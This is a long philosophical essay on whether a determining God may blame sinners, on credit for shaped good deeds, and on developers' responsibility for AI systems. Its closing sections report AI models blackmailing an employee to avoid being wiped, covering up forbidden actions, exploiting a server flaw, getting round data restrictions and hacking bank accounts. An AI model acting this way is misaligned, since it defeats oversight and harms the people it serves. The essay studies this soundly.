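In *Does God have the moral standing to blame?* (2018), Todd still thought that God couldn't rightly blame people whose acts he determined, because they wouldn't be responsible. But Todd argued that if compatibilism were true, God could blame them, so compatibilists who find this unacceptable should give up compatibilism.

Todd's argument depends on a theory of standing. He thinks Cohen's two grounds, hypocrisy and involvement, are one, because each removes standing only when it reveals that a critic isn't committed to the values the wrongdoer violated. He compares two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Each hears a rumour of an escape and orders a soldier named Thomas to investigate the fence and raise the alarm if he sees anyone. Thomas does so, and the guards execute the prisoners.

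The first commander, Steffen, is a convinced Nazi, so he can't blame Thomas for obeying. The second, Jonas, secretly opposes the regime and keeps his post to save as many prisoners as he can. He had to send someone and chose Thomas because he thought Thomas was most likely to show mercy. Todd judges that Jonas can blame Thomas, even though Jonas gave the same order as Steffen.

Todd applies this to a God who writes the world's script. God hates lying, but he includes some lies because the best script contains them. He disapproves of lying when he writes the script, and he still disapproves when the lies occur. Albert Einstein complained that a God who punished people for what he had made them do would be passing judgment on himself. Todd replies that God doesn't lie when a person in the script lies, and that God thinks he was right to bring the lie about. Whether he was right is part of the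 problem of evil, which Todd sets aside.

Capes answers that opposing lies in general is not enough. Jen opposes violence in general too, but she promoted this particular slap, and God promoted this particular lie. Capes then changes the story of Jonas. To keep his superiors' trust, Jonas must now make sure that the guards catch an escaping prisoner. He sends Mark, the soldier least likely to show mercy, reminds him sternly of his duty, and threatens to execute him if he disobeys. Mark raises the alarm and the prisoner dies. Jonas hates the outcome and is as committed to the prisoners as ever, but it would be grotesque for him to tell Mark afterwards that he should have disobeyed. The case avoids the distractions of Mob Hit because the victim is somebody else and Jonas has not betrayed Mark's trust as Jen betrayed George's.

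Another of Todd's examples seems to favour his view. Bob knows that Fred keeps stealing from his house but can't prove it. He invites Fred over, leaves something expensive in view, and films him taking it. Surely Bob can blame Fred, though Fred did just what Bob hoped. Capes thinks we are really blaming Fred for the earlier thefts. If Fred had never stolen before, and Bob had done all he could to tempt him, Bob's indignation would look much worse. This seems right, although many people would still let Bob prosecute Fred in the original story even if the filmed theft were the only one he could prove.

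Todd's claim that the two grounds are one is also open to doubt. In *Does Lack of Commitment Undermine the Hypocrite's Standing to Blame?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) argues that a lack of commitment is the wrong kind of thing to explain what is wrong with hypocrites, though he agrees that it can also undermine standing. If hypocrisy needs a different explanation, involvement might need its own.

Todd and Capes may disagree less than they seem to. Cohen distinguished expressing a moral opinion from condemning someone. Jonas can truthfully tell Mark that raising the alarm was wrong, and his commitment to the prisoners makes this sincere. But he can't protest against it, since he worked to bring it about. Similarly, a God who determined Judas's betrayal could tell Judas that it was wrong, and perhaps try to reform him. Capes's argument counts against divine wrath and punishment, which the traditional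 doctrine of judgment also includes.

### Do the other views of providence escape?

Capes thinks that most Molinists and open theists avoid the problem because on their views God usually permits sins without planning them, like the parent at the family gathering, and that rejecting determinism would not be enough by itself. Jen didn't determine what George would do, but she still lost her standing to blame him. A God who intentionally caused sins by some chancy process would lose his standing too.

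Todd defends the open theists' God against an objection from Pereboom, who cites a New Zealand study of boys with a weakened form of a gene linked to mood and aggression. Of those who had also suffered abuse, 85 percent turned to criminal or antisocial behaviour. Pereboom asks whether God could sincerely express frustration with them when he could have prevented both the defect and the abuse. Todd answers that God would blame them only as much as they deserved, and that failing to prevent a wrong doesn't always remove one's standing to blame the wrongdoer. If a terrorist threatens to kill twenty people unless Nigel kills five, Nigel can refuse and still blame the terrorist for killing the twenty.

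Molinists are less secure, because their God puts people in situations where he knows they will sin. For Capes and McKenna, this matters only if God wants the sin. But King thinks that Charlie lost his standing to blame Linus by knowingly leading him into temptation, even though Charlie didn't want him to give in, and the Molinist God does something similar whenever anyone sins. Molinists therefore have good reason to reject King's verdict on Charlie.

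Even on the narrower view, there are exceptions. Capes notes that Molinists and open theists can allow that God occasionally wills or even determines particular wrongs. Pharaoh's later refusals seem to be an example, and Visala finds it plausible that God lost his standing to blame Pharaoh by hardening his heart. If that is right, giving up determinism would restore God's standing to judge most sinners, but not to judge Pharaoh, at least for the refusals God arranged.

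### Who may still blame the wrongdoer?

The compatibilist Paul Russell holds that if God covertly controls us, he can't hold us accountable, but we can still hold one another accountable. Todd finds this absurd. He thinks that if God has really made people free and responsible, there must be enough distance between them and God for him to blame them. Capes's account supplies the explanation that Todd thought Russell lacked. George's wife didn't want him to hit Jen and did nothing to bring it about, so she can condemn him in good faith. Jen can't condemn him in good faith, although George is equally guilty whoever blames him.

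None of George's guilt has passed to Jen. If she was justified in provoking him, she has no guilt for the slap, yet she still can't blame him for it. Conversely, a mother who raised her son to steal shares the blame for his thefts, but she might regain her standing to blame him if she came to regret how she raised him. Todd says that Steffen could not criticise Thomas after the war unless he was also prepared to condemn himself, and a repentant mother can meet that condition, even though she still made her son a thief. A God who believes that he was right to ordain every sin can't meet it, since he has nothing to repent of.

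## When shaped people do good, who deserves the credit?

Shapers can make people good as well as bad. Hume's critic held that whoever starts a chain of causes gets the praise for its good results and the blame for its bad ones. That seems to leave a kind person with little credit for her kindness. Christians had argued about this long before Hume, usually as a question about grace, the help God gives people who haven't earned it. If someone does good only because of that help, it isn't obvious why God should reward her.

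### Pelagius and Augustine

Pelagius, an ascetic who taught in Rome around the year 400, divided a good deed into three parts: being able to do it, willing it and doing it. His opponent Augustine quotes him in *A Treatise on the Grace of Christ, and on Original Sin* as saying that the ability comes from God and the other two from us. Pelagius concluded that a person deserves praise for willing and doing good, then corrected himself: "Or rather, this praise belongs to man and to God."

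On this account, God contributes to a good deed the way someone who gives a child a piano contributes to the child's playing, but the child still has to want to play. The account applies equally to bad deeds, because the ability to tell the truth is also the ability to lie.

Augustine didn't trust Pelagius's correction, because it let God share the praise only for giving people the ability to do good, whereas Paul wrote that God works in people "both to will and to do". Augustine later worked out his own view in *Of Grace and Free Will*, with Paul as his example. He wrote it in 426 or 427 for the monks of Adrumetum in North Africa, because some people thought that defending grace meant denying free will.

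Paul had persecuted Christians, so he deserved punishment when grace came to him. Near the end of his life he wrote to Timothy that he had fought a good fight, and that the righteous Judge would give him a crown. Augustine agrees that Paul had merits by then and that God owed him the crown. But Paul had also asked the Corinthians what they had that they had not received. Augustine repeats this question and concludes, "It is His own gifts that God crowns, not your merits". He adds that merits which come purely from ourselves are evil, and that God doesn't crown them.

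Augustine leaves room for part of the Pelagian view. He says that the Pelagians could go on talking about human merits if they admitted that those merits were also God's gifts.

### Can anyone earn a gift?

The dispute outlived both men. Some Christians accepted that human nature had fallen but thought people could still take hold of grace by their own will, as Fordham University's *The Canons of the Council of Orange (529 AD)* explains. The Second Council of Orange, fourteen bishops meeting under Caesarius of Arles in what is now southern France, decided that even the first step towards faith requires grace. Heidelblog's *second council of orange on mans ability to do good* (2022) reprints the council's eighteenth canon, which says that good works earn a reward but unearned grace comes first and makes them possible. The twentieth canon says that "a man does nothing good for which God is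 not responsible".

According to Crossroads Initiative's *Council of Orange on Grace*, the bishops denied that God positively wills anyone's damnation, so they could trace good deeds to God without tracing bad ones to him. A theological determinist who accepts the canons still has to explain why God is not responsible for bad deeds in the same way.

In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 114), Aquinas asks how a creature could earn anything from God. A labourer earns his wages by giving his employer something the employer didn't have, but whatever a creature offers God came from God. Aquinas answers that people can merit a reward only because God has arranged for them to. God gives them their powers for a purpose, and those who use these powers freely receive what the powers were for. Plants and stones also reach the ends God set for them, but they merit nothing because they don't move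 themselves by free choice. If God owes the reward to anyone, he owes it to himself, because what he has arranged ought to happen.

Aquinas then considers the same good deed in two ways. The deed is equal in worth to eternal life so far as it comes from the grace of the Holy Spirit. It isn't equal so far as it comes from the person's free will, though a reward is still fitting. Nobody can merit the first gift of grace, because all merit of this kind depends on having received it.

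This explains fairly well how a reward can be both earned and given. A university may pay for a student's education and later award her a prize for her thesis. She still earned the prize, even though the university made the thesis possible. But the university didn't decide what she would write. If God decides every word, we need a further argument that she earned the prize.

### Glory to God and blame to human beings

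Many theological determinists follow the Westminster divines in giving God the glory for good deeds and human beings the blame for bad ones. In *Free Will*, Visala (2022) describes Paul's view that faith is a gift for which believers get no credit, and the third-century theologian Origen's reasoning that people can deserve praise or blame only for what they control. These ideas are hard to combine here because determinists think God determined Paul's perseverance and Judas's betrayal equally. If this puts Paul's perseverance beyond his control, it seems to do the same for Judas's betrayal.

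The privation theory can explain the asymmetry, since God could be the source of everything real in both Paul's deed and Judas's, while Judas is the source only of what his deed lacked. But a determinist must still show that God doesn't cause the lack, and the theory gives no reason to withhold praise from Paul. Aquinas compares sin to a limp caused by a crooked leg. On that comparison, Paul is like a straight leg, which contributes to the walking.

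Another possible basis is White's view that God intends good deeds but not sins. We usually praise people only for good they meant to do. If a factory owner cares only about profit, and her new process happens to clean up a river, she earns no praise for it. But if the process poisons the river, as she knew it would, we blame her even though she never wanted that. By this standard, God would earn praise for Paul's perseverance because he intended it, but not intending Judas's betrayal wouldn't be enough to clear him of blame for it. He would also need a good reason for bringing it about.

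If we add Turner's principle that nobody acts freely when he does what another agent has arranged for him to do, Judas stays responsible but Paul deserves no praise. This goes further than Augustine, who thought that Paul had merits and that they were God's gifts.

Rejecting the zero-sum view helps Augustine more. If there is no fixed amount of praise, Paul and God can both deserve it in full, and believers need not fear that admiring a saint robs God. They can still object to boasting, just as a violinist who deserves all her applause would be ungrateful to say that she owed her teachers nothing. However, by the same reasoning, God and Judas could both deserve full blame, so rejecting the zero-sum view supports sharing the praise but gives no ground for the asymmetry between praise and blame.

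Libertarians have a better basis for claiming credit. In her Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theological determinism, Vicens describes a case from Reginald Garrigou-Lagrange, a Dominican theologian. God gives two men grace to fight a temptation but doesn't determine which of them will cooperate, and only one does. Garrigou-Lagrange objected that God would then depend on the men for part of his knowledge. The case also raises a problem about credit, because the man who cooperated seems entitled to say he made the difference himself.

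A libertarian can reply that grace works unless somebody resists it. The man who gave in to temptation resisted grace, and that was his own doing. The other man didn't resist, and a drowning swimmer who lets a lifeguard tow him ashore hasn't rescued himself. This reply gives a principled reason to blame the first man without giving the second much to boast about. But it fits a single moment of acceptance better than decades of hard work like Paul's, and a determinist can't use it, since on that view God also determined who would resist.

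Susan Wolf's *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) defends the opposite asymmetry. She argues that someone can deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons even if she was bound to do it. If a woman loves her friend too much to be able to betray him, that doesn't count against her. But a person who could not have acted on good reasons doesn't deserve blame for failing to. If Wolf is right, a determinist should praise Paul and excuse Judas. Pereboom would treat them alike, because he thinks nobody deserves praise or blame in the basic sense. He allows, however, that God might still reward people to improve them.

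### Four kinds of credit

People mean several things by giving someone credit for a good deed, and one of them can be true without the others:

- The deed expresses the person's own values.
- The person deserves praise for it.
- It is the person's achievement, because it took effort, skill or sacrifice.
- Somebody owes the person gratitude for it.

Someone who returns a lost wallet without being tempted to keep it acts on her own values and deserves some praise, though she has achieved very little. A man who climbs a difficult mountain alone has achieved a great deal, but nobody owes him thanks.

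Philosophers writing about enhancement have mostly discussed praise and achievement. In *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt compare two runners who both hate training. Jacek forces himself to train. Maurice takes a drug that makes training less of a burden, so he trains more often and for longer. Both finish a marathon in 2 hours and 58 minutes. Maurice overcame less reluctance in each session, but he still ran every mile, so it would be strange to credit his time to the drug instead of him.

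Douglas (2018), in *Enhancement and desert*, examines three arguments that enhanced people deserve their rewards less. In his example, two students win places on a doctoral programme by getting the best marks in the entrance exam, but Acheson took a drug that improved her concentration and Baird didn't. Douglas finds that each argument either works only in special circumstances or rests on assumptions that make it much less interesting. The argument that the drug was unfair to the other candidates, for instance, fails if everyone could have had it.

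### A generous donor

Suppose Daniel gives £20,000, half of his savings, to a children's hospital. In one version of the story, his mother taught him to be generous by explaining why other people's needs mattered and letting him argue with her. In another, a colleague slips a drug into his coffee that makes him generous for an afternoon. In a third, the goddess Diana designs him from the start so that he will one day make this gift.

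| Source of Daniel's generosity | Does the gift express his values? | Does he deserve praise? | Is it his achievement? | Who deserves thanks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His mother's teaching | Yes | Yes, unless determinism rules it out | Yes, if giving was hard for him | Daniel, and perhaps his mother |
| A drug he didn't agree to take | No | No | No | Nobody |
| Diana's design | Yes | Philosophers disagree | Yes, if giving was hard for him | Daniel, and Diana if she wanted to help the children |

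Daniel's mother may deserve a good deal of credit, since raising a generous son can be an achievement, but her credit doesn't reduce Daniel's. He also owes her thanks that the hospital doesn't, because she gave him something that would be worth having even if he had never made this gift.

In the second version, the hospital should offer Daniel his money back when it learns about the drug. The colleague may have wanted to help sick children, but he used Daniel's savings to do it. The case would be harder to judge if the drug changed Daniel permanently, as the psychologists changed Sally. Frankfurt would presumably praise him at once for acting on his new character. A defender of the bypassing view would not praise him then, but might praise a gift he made ten years later, after questioning his new values and deciding to keep them.

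Consent also makes a difference. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes two women, Alison and Beth, who lose their tempers easily and cheat on their taxes and their partners. Each hears of a pill that would instantly make her honest, patient and loyal. Alison refuses it and reaches the same result through years of practice, while Beth takes it because she can't be bothered with the work. Beth chose the values that her later honesty expresses, so there is no reason not to praise her for an honest act. But Alison achieved something in becoming honest that Beth did not. The paper argues that the objection that enhancement cheapens achievement loses much of its force against psychedelics, virtual reality and AI when used for moral improvement, if they work roughly as advertised.

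Philosophers divide over Diana's Daniel much as they do over Ernie. Frankfurt and defenders of the bypassing view can praise him, and so can Wolf, even though she would excuse a robber whom Diana had designed to be unable to respond to good reasons. Turner would not praise him if Diana arranged his life in order to get this gift. His achievement is less controversial, since people call a world record an achievement without first asking whether determinism is true. Diana could have made Daniel give easily, or made him fight his own greed for a week before signing the cheque. If he fights and wins, he has made an effort, even though she knew how it would end.

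Gratitude is a harder case because many philosophers have thought that it presupposes free will, but at least part of it seems possible without free will. A child's parents can be glad that Daniel cared about strangers, and want to do something for him in return, whatever they believe about how he came to care.

Paul's conversion is close to the second version. Grace came to him in the middle of his life, without his asking, and turned him against what he had valued most. Someone who thinks that bypassing removes responsibility might doubt that Paul deserved praise for the first good things he did as a Christian. He has a stronger claim to credit for his final merits, since he spent years reasoning about his new faith, defending it in writing and suffering for it.

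### Rewards for a fair vote

Economists have tested whether people give praise the same way they give blame. In *Blame and Praise*, Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) put students in groups of five voters and five recipients. The voters chose one after another between a fair and an unfair division of 50 points, and the majority won. In one pair of options, the fair division gave everybody 5 points, and the unfair one gave each voter 9 and each recipient 1. A recipient who had seen all the votes could then give up an extra point to reward or punish the voters. Some recipients could only reward, some could only punish, and some could do both.

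Rewards and punishments followed similar patterns. Recipients who could only reward gave an average of 3.63 points after a fair result and 1.59 after an unfair one. Those who could only punish took away 4.04 points after an unfair result and 1.40 after a fair one. Recipients paid most attention to how each person had voted, so a voter who chose the fair division could be rewarded even if the majority outvoted her. After fair results, the voter who settled the outcome by casting the third vote for it received an average of 1.19 points, compared with 0.94 and 0.97 for the first two voters on the winning side. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the matching difference in punishment.

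A shaper differs from the first person to vote for the winning side, who got no special credit or blame. That voter went first, but she didn't give the others their values, and they could all ignore her. Her case therefore doesn't show that shapers deserve little credit.

Recipients who could both reward and punish did show something like an asymmetry. Their punishments still depended heavily on the result (2.84 points when it was unfair and 1.07 when it was fair), but their rewards hardly did (0.83 and 0.91). They had only seven points for both purposes, so they may have thought punishment was the better use of them. Recipients also differed more than the averages suggest. About half of those who could only reward, and half of those who could only punish, did so little or not at all.

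Researchers have studied manipulated good deeds less than manipulated crimes, but the psychologists David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey (2003) ran a closely related study of people who acted from overwhelming emotion. Participants blamed a man less for smashing a car window if uncontrollable anger had driven him to it, but they didn't praise a man any less for giving his only jacket to a homeless person if he had been overcome by sympathy. The researchers suggested that people expect us to welcome our kind impulses and to wish we were rid of our violent ones. If that is right, people might be readier to credit the drugged Daniel than to blame a man whom a drug had made violent, at least if Daniel was glad of the change afterwards. But the cases differ, because the drug was not part of Daniel's character, while sympathy was presumably part of the other man's.

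### Credit for work done with AI

People who use generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, face a similar question about how much of the result is theirs, though they aren't shaped agents. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that such people may earn less credit for good results than blame for bad ones. Carelessness can be enough to deserve blame for a harm, but deserving credit for a benefit takes some effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who submits an essay written by ChatGPT has done little to earn a good mark, but if the essay contains a damaging falsehood that she didn't check, her lack of effort doesn't excuse her.

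Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the work, there will be more "achievement gaps", useful results that no human can claim as an achievement. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that relying on AI reduces potential praise and increases potential blame. The increase in blame doesn't follow from the original argument, in which the standard for blame only stays the same. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes users as "losing on both sides", because they take full responsibility but share the credit with the system.

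*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin either wrote the post by hand, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

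Robin received less credit for using the standard model than for writing by hand, by about 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) Using the model made no clear difference to blame in the United States or China. In Britain it added about 11 points of blame, which gives some support to the stronger claim in *The Ethics of Generative AI*. But even without AI, Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, so AI can't fully explain that gap. Earp and colleagues also warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be directly comparable.

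Robin regained much of the lost credit by using a model trained on Robin's own writing. Robin got 14 to 18 points more with this model than with the standard one in Britain, the United States and Singapore, though the gain in China was small and could have been due to chance. The credit was not clearly lower than for writing by hand in any of the three countries where the two were compared. One participant explained that the post "would not exist without Robin's initial thoughts and work". People seem to trace credit back to earlier effort, much as philosophers trace Chuck's guilt back to the years when he made himself a killer.

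The researchers asked participants how much credit Robin deserved for the benefit, a question that combines several of the kinds of credit that Daniel's case separates. Someone might give Robin a low score because the post was no achievement, and still think that readers owed Robin thanks for publishing it. The researchers collected the answers between July and September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and people's expectations of authors may have changed since then.

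*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a later experiment that found a similar penalty in the workplace. Workers rated profiles that differed in accuracy and in how much the person had relied on AI. They marked people down for relying on AI, giving it about 36% of the weight they gave to accuracy. At that rate, a worker could make up for being 10 percentage points less accurate by using AI about 28 points less. The raters had previously had their own use of AI judged. The penalty is hard to justify as a measure of how useful someone's work is, but it makes more sense as a judgement of achievement.

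Some of the missing credit may go to the AI. Drewlo's *Who's to Blame?* reports a study by Louis Longin and colleagues in which people gave active AI assistants more credit than blame, even though they strongly regarded the assistants as tools. If people do treat AI this way, users have reason to feel that they lose credit for good outcomes without being relieved of as much blame for bad ones.

Users don't always get most of the blame, however. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. Robin could have read the post before publishing it, whereas this user had asked for nothing harmful and the AI chose the means. This is compatible with Porsdam Mann and colleagues' argument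 that carelessness is enough for blame, since the user may not have been very careless.

How researchers ask the question can also affect the answer. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people may blame themselves when a human-AI team makes a mistake. But its participants answered on a slider with themselves at one end and their teammate at the other, so they couldn't say that both were fully responsible. Mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) similarly had to divide up fault. Many blamed an AI system, and when the rules didn't let them assign it any fault, the blame often moved to the person who had used the AI, or even to the victim.

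## Do developers own what their AI systems do?

Robin may have been careless in publishing a harmful blog post without checking it, but it was the developer who gave the language model its habits. Companies that build AI systems are the closest thing today to Mele's goddess Diana, because they set an agent's dispositions before it has dealt with anyone.

Developers shape those dispositions through training rather than writing them line by line. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which enables it to imitate many kinds of character. They then train it on example conversations that show how an assistant should behave, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the responses that a scoring system rates highly. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, bases some of this training on a 20,000-word "constitution" describing the values and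 character it wants Claude to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses it with both the examples and the scoring. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that first training two models on different documents about their intended values could lead them to adopt different values, even when their later training in good behaviour was identical.

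A newly trained model seems more like Ernie than like Sally, since it had no settled character for the training to replace. Retraining a model that people have used for a year might be closer to what the psychologists did to Sally.

### Does being designed excuse a machine?

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that it does. His example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who looks after a sick girl. Klara comes to believe a construction machine is causing the illness. She can destroy the machine only by giving up some of her internal fluid, which would leave her less able to care for the girl. Some harm will follow whatever she does, and Courtenage asks whether she would be responsible for it.

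His answer doesn't depend on whether Klara is conscious. We don't hold small children responsible even though they are conscious, and we blame and boycott companies that we know have no feelings. He allows that a machine might have goals and a concept of harm, but he thinks it lacks control over its choices. He explains this by comparing two ways X could control Y. If X limits Y's options so that Y can choose only how to make a third person suffer, Y could still be responsible, because he may want that person to suffer. If X instead tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't form any other intention, Y isn't responsible.

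Courtenage thinks design works in the second way, because it gives a machine the beliefs and desires from which it acts. This applies even to machines that rewrite their own code, since the original design supplies their reasons for rewriting it. It also applies to machines that make random choices, because the designers decided to include them.

Frankfurt and other hard-liners would reply that it doesn't matter who gave an agent its character. But we can doubt the argument without going that far. Y, like Sally, had a mind of his own before X interfered with it, whereas Klara, like Ernie, was designed from the start. A defender of the bypassing view could therefore excuse Y and still hold Klara responsible. To rule this out, Courtenage needs the disputed premise of Mele's zygote argument, that design from the start is also an excuse.

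Turner's principle would supply that premise, but only for acts that the makers knowingly arranged. Klara would deserve no praise for kindness that her makers had arranged, but their design would not excuse her if she did something cruel that they had tried to prevent.

Courtenage's argument seems to excuse companies too, since their founders design them for a purpose. He answers that a company's decisions depend on human members whose wills its design didn't create. But List reports in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that neither robots nor organised groups are morally responsible. If they are right about groups, we couldn't blame Anthropic for anything Claude does, though we might still blame people who work there.

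Courtenage allows for one possible exception, a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from the happy people it meets. Its design might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible, though he doesn't say where the line would fall. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) notes that Claude's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles rather than on judging each situation. General instructions can also have a very strong influence, since a mother who makes her son honest has shaped more of his life than one who forbids him to steal. The newer constitution is therefore not necessarily a move towards weak design.

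Even if the hard line defeats Courtenage's excuse, it doesn't show that any present machine is responsible. Compatibilists still require a responsible agent to have abilities such as understanding moral reasons, and a machine might not have them.

### The responsibility gap

Courtenage doesn't say who should answer for the harm if the machine can't. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can answer for it. He reasoned that the makers of a learning machine are in principle unable to predict what it will do, and so "cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it". If the machine isn't responsible either, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias thought it was unrealistic to expect society to avoid such gaps by giving up these machines.

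Some apparent gaps in responsibility are cases where many people contributed to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing and exaggerated claims about reliability. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them. It is hard to blame the deaths on any one person, but that doesn't make everyone involved blameless.

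In other cases, nobody may notice an important choice. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that adds a feature to a program and in doing so decides how long the program will keep people's data. If a programmer approves the work without noticing this, perhaps nobody has made that decision deliberately.

List thinks real responsibility gaps are possible, and compares them with the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, yet no individual bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to warrant. List would hold the company itself responsible. He tentatively suggests that some AI systems could be responsible too, though he warns that wanting to fill a gap is not enough to show that they are. In the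 meantime, he would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers had made them capable of moral agency or somebody had agreed to accept liability.

List worries that the total human responsibility may fall short of the harm. This assumes that a harm calls for a certain amount of responsibility, which is close to the zero-sum view. Without that assumption, some AI accidents may be nobody's fault, like some bridge accidents. But Matthias also claims that makers have an excuse whenever they couldn't predict what a machine would do, and List himself rejects this.

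List compares a system's designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but don't normally answer for what those children do as adults. The comparison is rather favorable to developers because, unlike parents, they can test what they make in thousands of invented situations before releasing it, and they can sell copies of it.

### Medieval theology and a taxi

Kirby and Danks (2024), in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, suggest that theologians such as Aquinas, Duns Scotus and William of Ockham can help with this question. These theologians asked how people could be responsible for their acts if God had designed them and knew what they would do. Kirby and Danks base an answer on the medieval distinction between intellect and will. On a rainy day, you use your intellect to decide to take an umbrella and your will to choose the red one over the blue one. The more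 your intellect determines what you do, the less responsible you are. If it left you only one option, one might even conclude that God was responsible, because he gave you your intellect.

Kirby and Danks apply this to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The developers supply the taxi's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and what it can do. If they wrote explicit rules for crosswalks, the accident comes from that intellect and they are responsible. But if the crosswalk was painted unusually, or the taxi had learned something from its surroundings that the developers didn't have in mind, Kirby and Danks attribute the accident mainly to the taxi's "will" and conclude that the taxi is responsible. They admit that they disagree with each other about what should happen next.

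The essay is useful because it considers what each party contributed instead of looking for a single culprit. But it treats whatever the developers didn't expect as the taxi's own choice. Kirby and Danks themselves call such systems essentially deterministic, and they say a taxi almost certainly lacks abilities that most philosophers require for responsibility, such as the ability to shape its own values. A taxi that misreads strange paint hasn't chosen anything the way a person chooses an umbrella. The theology also helps developers less than the essay suggests. Aquinas thought that God was at work in the will as well as the intellect, so tracing an act to the will didn't remove God's part in it.

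A careful developer would test the system on unusual crosswalks. If the developers never did, the accident may be more their fault than if they had written a sensible rule that failed once.

### How much do developers foresee?

Unlike a God who determines everything, developers can be surprised by what their creations do, and they often are. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, a model reads emails showing that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated why Claude did this and tried to prevent it.

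They now think the blackmail was largely due to a gap in Claude's safety training. They also considered whether the training meant to make Claude behave well, or some other training, had encouraged blackmail by accident. Most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools for taking action. They suggest that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, probably from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that the model behaved worse in a similar test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

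Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests, which lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times the size, and they improved the model's behaviour more on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

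Developers can therefore change a model's character a great deal, but they have to experiment to find out what each method does. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic needs ways of looking inside its models partly "to anticipate how our training will shape model alignment in the future". Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent version, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may learn less by reading what it writes.

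Hume's critic said that God "foresaw", "ordained" and "intended" every human crime. Anthropic did not foresee, ordain or intend Claude's blackmail. As with Aquinas's limp, the fault also came partly from another source, in this case stories that other people had written. But the developers chose to train a model on those stories, and they decided what the later training would cover.

Developers can also claim something like the asymmetry that the Westminster divines wanted for God. If Claude persuades a user not to falsify records, it does what its developers trained it to do, and they deserve some credit. They didn't want the blackmail and worked to get rid of it. This clears them of intending harm but not, by itself, of blame, as with the factory owner and the river.

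### Is ignorance an excuse?

We usually excuse people who couldn't reasonably have known that their acts would cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who, as an experiment, released one of the first computer worms, a program that copies itself. It spread much faster than he expected. In 1990, the researcher Batya Friedman asked whether he had been negligent, given how little experience people had with worms. Nobody would accept ignorance as an excuse for releasing one today, because the danger is now well known.

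Developers are losing a similar excuse, that they could not foresee what their models would do. OpenAI writes that models which appear aligned in its tests "may not be robustly aligned in production systems". Lindsey mentions attacks by AI systems on real people's computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. A company that knows this can predict that its model will sometimes overstep, even if it cannot predict exactly how.

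Matthias overlooks this difference. A drug company can't predict which patient will react badly to a new pill, yet we would blame it for selling the pill without proper trials. In the same way, a developer may be to blame for releasing a model even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm.

Releasing a model that nobody fully understands can still be justified. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was safe enough. To justify a release in the same way, a developer's tests must provide similar evidence about the harms its model could do. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5, a model they consider far safer than its predecessors, would choose to take catastrophic action. They also say that models aren't yet capable enough for failures like blackmail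 to pose catastrophic risks. If the gap in testing is tolerable because of those limited capabilities, it will stop being tolerable as models become more capable.

Curley's charge of recklessness fits developers better than it fits the God of the open theists, because developers can usually learn more by delaying a release and testing for longer. They won't learn everything, but if they stop testing early to release sooner, their remaining ignorance is partly their own doing.

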